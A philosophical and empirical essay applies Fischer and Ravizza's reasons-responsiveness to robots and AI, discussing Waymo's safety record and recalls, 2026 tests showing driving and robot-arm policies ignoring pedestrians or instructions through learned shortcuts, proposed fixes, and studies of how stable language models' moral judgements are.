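In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) wrote that he had become open to a stronger condition. He proposed "spheres of responsiveness", in which reacting to remote and extreme reasons, such as the fire, would not necessarily be enough for responsibility. He admitted that the borders of these spheres might be hard to draw. He added that the spheres are compatible with reactivity being all of a piece, because someone who is able to react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular situation.

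For a robot, the claim is a guess about its design, and it is correct for some designs. Suppose the parcel robot's software sends the same "give way" signal to the same braking routine whatever the robot detects. One successful stop for a cyclist is then good evidence that the robot would also stop for a child detected at the same distance and speed. This inference may not hold for a trained network. Training adjusts the network's outputs on the examples it receives, and does not require the link between recognising a person and stopping to be equally reliable in every situation.

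Suppose the robot was running late in 20 of the 188 logged scenes in which it detected someone. It gave way in only 12 of those 20, but in all of the other 168. Its reaction rate is therefore 60% when it is late and 100% when it is on time. The robot may always have the power to stop, since its brakes work and it would have stopped for the same person on a less busy day, but that doesn't help us predict what it will do when it is late.

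A defender of the claim might reclassify the eight failures. If the planner lowered the score for driving on when it detected the person, but still ranked driving on first because of the delay, it recognised a reason without recognising that the reason was sufficient. On Fischer and Ravizza's definitions, that would be a failure of receptivity. This is fair, so a tester should say which column such cases go in. But if we count every failure to act as a failure of receptivity, reactivity is all of a piece only because we have reclassified the exceptions.

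Real vehicles can also detect a hazard but react to it inadequately. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. These cars can stop for other things.

### A good average and a freeway ban

Waymo's safety figures and its trouble on freeways in November 2026 show how much an average can leave out. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, covers both. According to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a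 car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

The good average is consistent with the ban. The average counts injury crashes, so a car that drives through a closure without hurting anyone contributes only safe miles. It also comes mostly from ordinary streets, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), which explains how the company matched human drivers to its cars by vehicle, road type and city. The software kept changing while the cars covered those miles, so in the terms of a reasons-responsiveness test, the average pools several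 mechanisms. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the total.

Independent figures also vary by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analyzed about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

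In May, seven Waymo cars had already driven between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this type of incident to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a failure of reactivity and the second a failure of receptivity. Waymo didn't report how many there were of each, and its software update addressed both. Because its explanation concerns the spring incidents, we can't use it to explain those that came after the update.

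Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The eleven incidents show that the problem had returned, but to calculate a failure rate we would also need the number of closures that the cars handled properly. We would need the logs to tell which failures were in detection and which were in reaction. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state will review its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect construction zones and respond to them.

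Meanwhile, the cars have kept carrying passengers on city streets. Restricting them only where they had repeatedly failed seems reasonable for a mechanism that performs well on average but has a known weakness. The company behind the parcel robot could similarly restrict its use if it failed only on steep hills or in the rain. But the company can't keep wheelchair users off the pavement, so a robot that detects only one in five of them should not be on it, however well it detects everyone else.

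## What tests on driving systems and robot arms have found

In 2026, several research groups ran similar tests on driving systems and robot arms, changing either the scene or the instruction. Policies with excellent benchmark scores often did not respond to the fact that should have determined their actions.

Most of these tests don't involve moral reasons. A pedestrian in a car's path is a moral reason to brake, but a robot arm's reason for picking up an object is usually just that the user asked for the mustard and not the tape. The tests also cover few kinds of scenes, mostly pedestrians near slow or stationary cars, vehicles stopped in the road, and household objects on a table.

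### Pedestrians who barely changed the plan

Yang and colleagues tested six published driving policies by removing pedestrians from recorded street scenes. LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 turn sensor readings directly into a planned path. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements. The tests used 246 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM and 236 images from nuScenes, another collection of recordings.

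A response counted as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the planned path by at least half a metre on average and took it at least half a metre further from the pedestrian. Of the 787 combinations of scene, speed and policy that needed a reaction, only 15 (1.9%) contained genuine avoidance. For the median plan, seeing the pedestrian added at most 3 cm of clearance.

When the pedestrian did affect a plan, the plan often moved the wrong way. Of the 121 plans that moved noticeably at the recorded speeds, 43 ended up farther from the pedestrian and 42 ended up closer. SimLingo produced 32 of the 42 that ended up closer, perhaps partly because its developers had trained it in a simulator and the real images were unfamiliar.

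In the table below, the benefit of seeing the pedestrian is the average of four changes in the plan's safety, such as whether it avoids a collision and how close it comes to the pedestrian. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A plan collides if it crosses the place where the pedestrian was at that moment in the recording. The human driver's actual path scored 0.57, although it differs from the policies' plans for other reasons too.

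| Policy | Planned distance as a multiple of the human driver's | Benefit of seeing the pedestrian | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / removed | Benchmark rank, all scenes | Benchmark rank, scenes near pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% / 9.2% | 4 | 2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% / 10.7% | 5 | 3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% / 6.1% | 3 | 6 |
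| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% / 36.6% | 6 | 4 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% / 29.8% | 1 | 5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% / 11.2% | 2 | 1 |

AutoVLA had the best NAVSIM score over all 783 Singapore scenes but ranked fifth on the 246 scenes near pedestrians. Differences in the overall score came almost entirely from rules about where on the map a car may drive, so a policy could rank first without responding to people. Alpamayo-1.5 is more worrying because it ranked first even on the scenes near pedestrians, yet its plans collided just as often when the pedestrian was visible as when the researchers had removed them.

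DiffusionDrive had few collisions because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver. A parcel robot that moved very slowly along the pavement would also hit few people, whether or not it detected them, so anyone who made it faster would need to test it again.

Darkening the images changed every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. Slowing down would have been reasonable, but DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster, which nothing in the scene could justify. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six that also uses a laser scanner, planned to go 8% slower.

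These results come from single moments in recordings, so a policy that planned to drive on might still have braked half a second later. The added speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second also gave some policies conflicting inputs. These policies take several images in a row, which showed a stationary car while the speed input indicated a moving one. But genuine avoidance was just as rare at the recorded speeds, occurring in one of the 53 cases that needed a reaction.

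Yang and colleagues also checked whether results from one city hold in another. They made seven predictions from the Boston images before calculating any Singapore results, and four were correct. The policies ranked in roughly the same order in both cities for how far they planned to drive and how steady their plans were. But only 60% of the individual scores stayed within the range estimated in Boston, so a tester should not expect a detection or reaction rate to stay the same in a new city.

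### Stopped cars in a simulator

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) let Alpamayo-1.5 keep planning as it approached an obstacle. They first built 144 simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, and versions of the same sites without it. When the obstacle was there, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

They then let the policy drive in a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. In 38 scenes with another car ahead, they either let that car drive on or made it stop. Alpamayo-1.5 never hit the other car when that car drove on. When the other car stopped, Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid it in 24 of the scenes, and hit it in 13 of those. In a similar test, they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes. The rate of frontal collisions rose from about one in four to about four in five, even though gentle braking would have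 been enough to stop in time.

The policy did slow down for the stopped car, by about 2 metres per second compared with the runs in which the other car drove on. It would therefore have passed a test that counted any slowing as a response. This is a good reason to define the expected response as "stop before reaching the car" rather than "slow down".

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time in 120 recordings to find out what the plans depended on. Removing the car's recent speed changed its planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The policy mostly planned to keep the car at its current speed. The cameras had much more influence on steering.

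A simple classifier could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the obstacle was there from the network's internal signals. This suggests a failure of reactivity, although a network can contain information without treating it as a reason. The same caution applies to a result in *SparseWAM* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who inserted pedestrians into scenes, removed the car in front, and changed the weather and lighting. Their model's internal summary of the scene changed mainly when the edit affected how the car should drive. Written explanations also call for caution. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), models stopped mentioning an object once it was gone, but the planned path did not always follow the new explanation.

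### Arms that carry out the old task

With a robot arm, a tester can keep the scene fixed and change the instruction, so that the user's request is the reason to pick up one object rather than another. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language*, using scenes from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark in which arms move household objects. They wrote 50 new tasks that were physically possible in these scenes but that the models had rarely or never practised there, such as picking up an object that had previously been part of the background. They ran each new task 50 times, and also ran the original tasks with no instruction.

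| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, normal instruction: completed it | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Original task, no instruction: completed it anyway | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| New instruction: touched the object it named | 4.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| New instruction: completed the new task | 0.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| New instruction: completed the original task instead | 78.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% |

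Without an instruction, π0.5 still completed the task it had been trained on in that scene about half the time, though the right response was presumably to wait. In one group of LIBERO tasks, which share a scene and differ only in their instructions, no model succeeded in more than about 10% of runs without an instruction. A benchmark in which each scene has its own task can therefore give a high score to a policy that barely uses the instruction.

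The models may have failed some of the new tasks because they lacked the skill, so it helps to count separately whether the gripper touched the right object. Fang and colleagues also removed the familiar target from some of the scenes and gave the same new instructions. Averaged over the three models, the share of runs in which the arm touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do more than they had shown while the familiar object was in view.

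The researchers repeated the test on a real arm, after training π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and usually one demonstration of each alternative. One scene had three identical white cups, so every instruction called for the same grasp. When asked for the cup on the left, the arm reached for the practised one in the middle in eight of ten trials. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, it chose wrongly in only one of 20 trials when asked for one of the two less familiar drinks. In a longer task, the arm had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, it often still added the banana.

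Other tests support this finding but also qualify it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions by swapping in other targets, arbitrary nouns and unrelated sentences, both in simulation and on real robots. The changes affected the models' internal predictions but had little influence on the final movement. *InstructMove* (2026) reports tests of π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes. The instruction helped to determine what the arm picked up, since the model could find a new object when the instruction clearly identified it. But the model often grasped something even when the instruction gave it no valid target.

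### A score far below chance

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a set of ten simulated tasks with 60 variations. In one of them, the arm has to choose between a red and a blue object, one above the other, and the instruction specifies either a colour or a position. The models had been trained on all the objects, positions and movements, but the test combined them in new ways. In training on instructions about "red", the red object was the lower one, but in the test it was on top.

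| Correct object chosen when asked for | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.6 | Being-H0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top one | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| The bottom one | 50% | 100% | 30% |
| The red one | 70% | 5% | 95% |
| The blue one | 35% | 5% | 45% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, and if GR00T-N1.6 had ignored the colour words, its average over the two colours would also have been about 50%. Its score of 5% means that the words strongly affected its choice, but in the wrong way. "Red" sent the arm down, wherever the red object was. The model responded to the word but not to the reason, which was that the user wanted the red object. Being-H0.5 instead tended to choose whatever was on top, and it scored 95% for "red" only because the red object was on top.

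Every score in the table is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 trials for each instruction. In that case, 35% could easily be chance. The result for GR00T-N1.6 is very unlikely to be chance, because a model choosing at random would get one or none right out of 20 only about once in 50,000 such tests. However, that result is for a version in which the researchers, following the developer's advice, had trained only the parts that produce actions and left the parts that process images and language unchanged.

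The BeTTER tests also varied the order of the steps. The models had learned to pack a burger and then either fries or a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, no model succeeded in more than 15% of trials, compared with 40% to 75% for the sequences they had trained on. They tended to start with the burger, as in training. Another test began with one burger on the table instead of the usual two. The models skipped it and went to the fries, because in training a single remaining burger had meant that the first one was already packed.

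A real arm running π0.5 made similar mistakes. It had learned to put a lemon and then a mangosteen into a basket. If the mangosteen was missing, it put the lemon in the basket and then grasped at the air where the mangosteen should have been. If the lemon was already in the basket, it often froze, although the mangosteen was within reach.

### Words that override the camera

The three models that Fang and colleagues tested often followed the scene and neglected the instructions. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found the opposite problem, in which an instruction sends the arm to where the object used to be. They tested six models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

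The first test swapped the requested object with another one and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models reached for the requested object's old place, where the other object now stood, in 796 of 800 runs, and they never reached the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, reached it in 42 of 200 runs and went to its old place in 121.

We can't tell from this swap alone whether the arms were following the scene or the words, because both had led to that place during training. The researchers then restored the original scene and asked for a different object, which the models had learned to pick up from another place. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA ignored the new request in all 100 runs each and went to where the scene's original target stood, as did SmolVLA in 167 of 200 runs. In 197 of 200 runs, π0 instead went to where the newly requested object had stood during training, as did π0-FAST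 in 191 and π0.5 in 157. The words affected where these last three models moved the arm, but they sent it to a location learned in training rather than to the object in view.

π0.5 follows the scene in one study and the words in another. This may be partly because the targets in these LIBERO tasks all stood in one of two places. If the old and new targets had stood in the same place during training, an arm that followed the words to a remembered place would appear to be following the scene. Some of the failures that Fang and colleagues attribute to the scene could therefore have come from the words. Many of their new tasks also involved objects that the models had never learned to pick up, so the models had no remembered place to associate with the words.

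The size of the move matters too. In another set of scenes, π0.5 reached every object that the researchers had moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved further. If they had tested only small moves, they would have concluded that π0.5 followed the object reliably.

### Why a shortcut works as well as the reason

These policies mostly learn by copying demonstrations. Training adjusts them to predict what the demonstrator did, regardless of which features of the situation they use. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) argue in *PerturBot* that this is the common cause of such failures. If a cue always accompanies the real reason, a policy that relies on the cue will match the demonstrations as well as one that responds to the reason.

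Suppose the parcel robot learned from 1,000 recordings of an operator steering it. In 500 of them, a pedestrian stepped out, by coincidence always beside a dropped kerb, and the operator stopped the robot. In the other 500 there was no pedestrian or dropped kerb, and the robot drove on. The rules "stop for people" and "stop at dropped kerbs" both fit all 1,000 recordings, and both would fit another 1,000 of the same kind.

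Liu and colleagues express this in terms of information. Let d be the decision, e the evidence that ought to settle it and s the shortcut. Then

I(d; e | s) = I(d; e) − R.

I(d; e) is how much information the evidence gives about the decision, and R is how much of that information the shortcut already gives. In the example, I(d; e) is 1 bit, because knowing whether a person was there is enough to identify which of two equally common actions was taken. R is also 1 bit, because knowing about the kerb is enough too. The difference is zero, so once we know about the kerb, knowing about the person tells us nothing more about the decision. If the recordings contained all four combinations of person and kerb equally often, R would be zero and only the person would predict the stop.

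The difference is also zero if the demonstrator's decision never varies. A skilled operator rarely misses an object, so in successful demonstrations the gripper always lifts after it closes. A policy trained on these demonstrations has no examples that would teach it to check its grip first. When Liu and colleagues made the gripper close on nothing, a standard version of π0.5 lifted it anyway in 82% of trials.

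This explanation fits the robot-arm results well. "Red" had always gone with a downward movement, and each object had always stood in the same place. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes when they blocked the instruction's direct influence on its movements. Following the shortcut took the arm to the same place as following the real reason, so nobody would have noticed the shortcut until the object moved.

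The cause is less certain for driving. A driver's recent speed is a good predictor of their speed over the next few seconds, and careful drivers seldom head straight for a stationary obstacle at speed, so recordings contain few examples of it. Cercola and colleagues found 273 recorded moments in which a stationary object was near the car's path, but most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and none required braking. Alpamayo-1.5's plans ran into these objects 2.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% in the simulated scenes. This explains why tests on ordinary recordings don't reveal the problem. Training on such recordings could plausibly have caused it too, but the researchers did not vary the training data to find out.

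*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* puts more emphasis on the hardware. A robot has to react quickly, so developers use small networks and low-resolution images. In one experiment, giving a model a single small image instead of several detailed ones cut its score for locating objects from 29.5 to 7.5 out of 100. But poor vision alone would make an arm choose more or less at random. It would not make the arm move down whenever somebody asked for the red object, so regularities in the training data must have played a part. Poor vision may help explain why a shortcut was easier to learn than the real reason.

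### How far the fixes have helped

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of the instruction, a method they call counterfactual action guidance. The program works out one action a₁ with the instruction and another a₀ without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary action. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5, so an instruction that would have moved the arm 4 cm further left now moves it 6 cm. On their 50 new simulated tasks, π0.5 touched the right object in 40.5% of runs instead of 30.8%, and completed the task in 16.8% instead of 13.2%. When they trained a separate model to supply a₀, these figures rose to 46.3% and 21.7%, though the arm still failed in almost four out of five runs. On the real arm, this version raised the success rate by 17 percentage points on average.

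Zhang and colleagues retested the method and confirmed that it helped with new instructions. When objects had been moved, it could make the robot less successful, because exaggerating the effect of the words also exaggerates their tendency to send the arm to the object's old place. For a can of soup, it reduced successful reaches from 21 in 50 to 5 in 50. The version without the separate model also lowered success on the original tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

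The paper's own method separates two effects of the instruction. It strengthens the effect that works through the image, where the instruction picks out the named object, and cancels the words' direct effect on movement. In the LIBERO tasks with swapped objects, the method raised the share of runs in which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2%. The method did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the model already had trouble identifying from its name.

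For driving, Cercola and colleagues added a term that pushes the planned path away from an obstacle while the network is generating the path. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. Real cars don't receive exact positions, so the researchers also estimated the position from the network's internal signals. At sites they had not used to develop the estimate, 11.7% of plans ran into the obstacle, compared with 65.0% without the added term.

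The network had therefore been able to produce the right braking all along. As with the parcel robot when it was running late, though, its ability to stop did not reliably predict whether it would.

PerturBot changes the training data instead. Liu and colleagues inserted distracting objects into images from the robot's wrist camera, wrote more detailed descriptions of what the arm was doing, and added accurately labeled clips of random and failed movements. They then told a real arm to put a named object into a named container, in 50 arrangements that were not in its training data. The success rate rose from 42% to 84%. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48%, as we would expect if the new demonstrations contained the same shortcuts as the old ones.

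The distracting objects helped only when they were kept out of the space between the gripper and its target. When the researchers allowed them anywhere in the image, the success rate was 40%, slightly worse than with no distractors. An object in the way is a reason to move differently, but the recorded movement stayed the same, so the training data contained the wrong response. People who edit scenes for training have to distinguish relevant from irrelevant changes as carefully as testers do.

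The study also offers a score, GroundFscore, that combines both kinds of change. R is the size of the policy's response to irrelevant changes (a different R from the one in the information formula), and S is how much of the required response it makes to relevant ones. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. When Liu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, distracting objects diverted the arm in only 12% of trials instead of 68%, but its success rate fell to 26% because it could no longer see its targets either. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided these failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate. Computing the score requires no robot runs, only pairs of inputs and recordings of what an expert did in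 each case.

Even after the new training, the arm went for a distracting object in 20% of trials and lifted an empty gripper in 24%. Its GroundFscore was between 0.53 and 0.62, depending on the type of shortcut. Relabelling old recordings can't add behaviour that nobody recorded, such as opening the gripper and trying again after a miss. Someone can demonstrate that behaviour for an arm, but the missing recordings for a car would include hard braking for people who step into the road, and those have to be made with dummies and simulators.

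## What tests of moral sensitivity in language models have found

Fischer and Ravizza require that some of the reasons a mechanism recognises be moral. A parcel robot that responded only to kerbs, battery levels and delivery times would not meet this condition, however regular its responses were. Most tests for moral reasons involve language models, the networks behind chatbots, because researchers can easily rewrite a story and ask the model about it again.

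### From chatbots to robots

The results matter for robots because some robots now use a language model as their planner. One example is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes as a high-level brain for robots. The model takes in video and speech, plans the steps of a task and passes them to a separate vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A weakness in the general model's moral judgement could therefore carry over to the robot, although the extra robotics training may change it. In the card, Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on the planner for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transport.

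Written scenarios leave out much of what such a robot has to do. If the text says a child is standing next to the robot, the writer has already picked her out of the scene and decided she is worth mentioning. A real robot would have to find her among the bins and parked bicycles.

A written scenario also doesn't put the model under time pressure. When Gemini Robotics ER 2 searches a video for the moment when, say, a cup becomes full, its answer is off by 0.96 seconds on average, long enough for a robot moving at walking pace to cover about a metre.

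The model also produces only text, which another system has to carry out. Robot arms have often repeated a practised task when instructed to do a different one, so a planner could recognise the right reason and command the right step without changing how the robot moves.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. Most checked whether models agreed with human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object that such scenarios often highlight the morally relevant features in advance. Three studies from 2026 address part of this problem by changing the scenario, or how the question is asked, and checking whether the answer changes.

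### Finding the same features amid noise

The most encouraging of the three results comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines moral sensitivity as the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and use them as the basis for action. It tests whether models can identify those features.

In one study, researchers had GPT-5.4 write short moral stories and selected 1,000 of them, covering matters such as harm, cheating and betrayal in settings from friendships to public institutions. They then made noisy versions by adding an unrelated anecdote, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed every morally relevant feature they could find in the original and noisy versions.

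To compare two lists, the researchers used another network to turn the text into vectors, which point in similar directions when the meanings are similar. If one list has features u₁ to uₙ and the other has features vⱼ, the score is

similarity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ).

The measure scores each feature by its best match in the other list. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for two unrelated stories scored 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model's scores fell to about that level under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failures. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, which the researchers interpret as the model dividing the same content differently.

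The researchers admit that a model could do well by giving the same generic list every time. The eight models probably didn't do this, because a model that did would have scored just as high in the comparison with unrelated stories. But the test can't show that the lists were right, so the researchers rely on earlier studies of how well models handle stories without noise.

A high average can also hide a missing feature. Suppose a planner lists ten features of a street scene, and after some noise nine of them reappear with a similarity of 0.9 each. The tenth, that a wheelchair user needs the full width of the pavement, is gone, and its closest match scores 0.6. The average is still 0.87, higher than any of the eight models' averages. A tester who cares about particular reasons should therefore check each one separately.

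### Verdicts that depend on the telling

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that models were much less steady when asked for verdicts. The study used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or say that they needed more information.

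Another model rewrote each story in 11 ways meant to preserve the conflict. The researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict. The last three rows of the table give the results for 100 of the original stories.

| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface details | A different time of day | 7.5% |
| A persuasive sentence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 10.8% |
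| Point of view | The same story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | In the system message, which sets up the chat | 22.5% |
| Freedom of the answer | Open advice instead of a choice of verdicts | 55.0% |

When models judged the same story three times, their three verdicts did not all match in 8.3% of cases on average. The researchers conclude that the surface edits had no effect beyond this noise. But their comparison slightly overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to differ from their majority. The surface edits probably had a small effect, and the change in point of view clearly had a larger one.

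Some changes of verdict are reasonable, because some of the persuasive sentences add evidence, such as the narrator's admission that they have reacted this way before. Verdicts that no one was at fault also changed several times as often as verdicts blaming the other party, which suggests that many of these cases had more than one acceptable answer. Still, 58% of the changes that followed edits to the story were between giving the narrator some blame and giving them none.

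In one case, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four switched to blaming him. His confidence might be evidence about his character, but it doesn't change what he did to her.

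The 55% figure for open advice needs particular caution because another model sorted the advice into verdicts, and two human readers agreed on the category only 66% of the time. Many replies also gave no verdict. But sorting errors can't explain why moving the same instructions to the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, compared with 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If a robot's planner is a language model, its standing instructions should count as part of the mechanism, so an engineer who moves or rewords them should test the result as a new mechanism.

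### Unrelated stories and pictures

Morally irrelevant things may affect human moral judgement. In one psychology experiment, pleasant smells seemed to make people more helpful. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models. They collected 30 short anecdotes and 30 pictures, split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant anecdote might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell.

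They placed these before questions from three existing collections. The first asks a model to choose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The second asks whether an everyday action is wrong, and the third uses conflicts from Reddit. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three small models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). GPT-4.1 is probably far larger, though its developer has not published its size.

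Unpleasant anecdotes generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, whose probability of choosing that action fell by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in cases with a clearly better option. Most of that drop probably came from adding any anecdote at all, because pleasant and neutral ones also lowered Llama's probability. In the model where unpleasant and neutral anecdotes differed most, the unpleasant ones lowered the probability in these clear cases by only slightly more than 10 points compared with the neutral ones.

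GPT-4.1 was much steadier, and the anecdotes did not significantly shift its judgements of everyday actions or of the Reddit conflicts. Pictures, which the researchers tried on only two small models, had much weaker effects than text. The largest average drop they caused was 1.14 points, compared with the result without a picture.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect in the clear cases but did not remove it. In one such run, Qwen3-4B reasoned about what the user was likely to do after living with an untidy roommate mentioned only in the anecdote. The model seems to have been predicting the user's behaviour instead of working out what was right.

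### Why the results differ

The optimistic study, by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, reused the 30 anecdotes that Shaw and colleagues had selected for the pessimistic one, so the anecdotes don't explain the difference. But it used newer and mostly much larger models and had them reason at length. Shaw and colleagues found their biggest effects in small models, which had to answer the questions about actions immediately with "A" or "B".

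How often a model changes its verdict also depends on what is changed in the prompt. GPT-4.1 was fairly steady when Shaw and colleagues put an unrelated anecdote before the question, but it often changed its verdict when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions. Reasoning does not fully prevent these changes, as four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall.

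The studies also asked models for different things. A model could list the same features before and after a change and still reach a different verdict by weighing them differently. *Discerning What Matters* separates five abilities: identifying relevant features, weighing them, assigning moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. The optimistic result concerns only the first. None of the three studies asked the same models for both a list of features and a verdict on the same cases, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions and how much from differences in the models.

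The list and the verdict don't correspond exactly to receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity includes recognising that a reason is *sufficient*, which requires weighing it against others, so an unstable verdict can be a failure of receptivity even if the list is perfect. The questions about which action to take come closest to testing reactivity, but printing "A" is no harder than printing "B", whereas a robot may have to brake hard or give up on a delivery.

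For a parcel robot that uses a language model as its planner, a tester could separate the steps by asking the planner which facts in the scene matter, then asking whether any of them is enough reason to stop, and finally letting the robot drive. The questions may affect the driving, so the tester should put them to a copy of the planner.

### Right answers without moral reasoning

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete way of testing. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model's training data may include the standard dilemmas and many people's comments on them, so the model may repeat a good answer without working anything out. The paper calls this the facsimile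 problem. It matters in practice because a remembered answer may be of no use in a new situation.

The proposal includes questions that are unlikely to appear in the training data. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. A model that has only memorised familiar cases should answer it poorly. One good answer would not prove competence, since the model may have seen a similar question, so the proposal calls for a set of tests.

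Other questions would vary the details systematically. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the first kind of detail and ignore the second. Testers should also repeat each question in different words and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

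This is very close to a test of reasons-responsiveness, which makes both relevant and irrelevant changes. The three studies did only part of it, mostly making changes that should not affect the answer.

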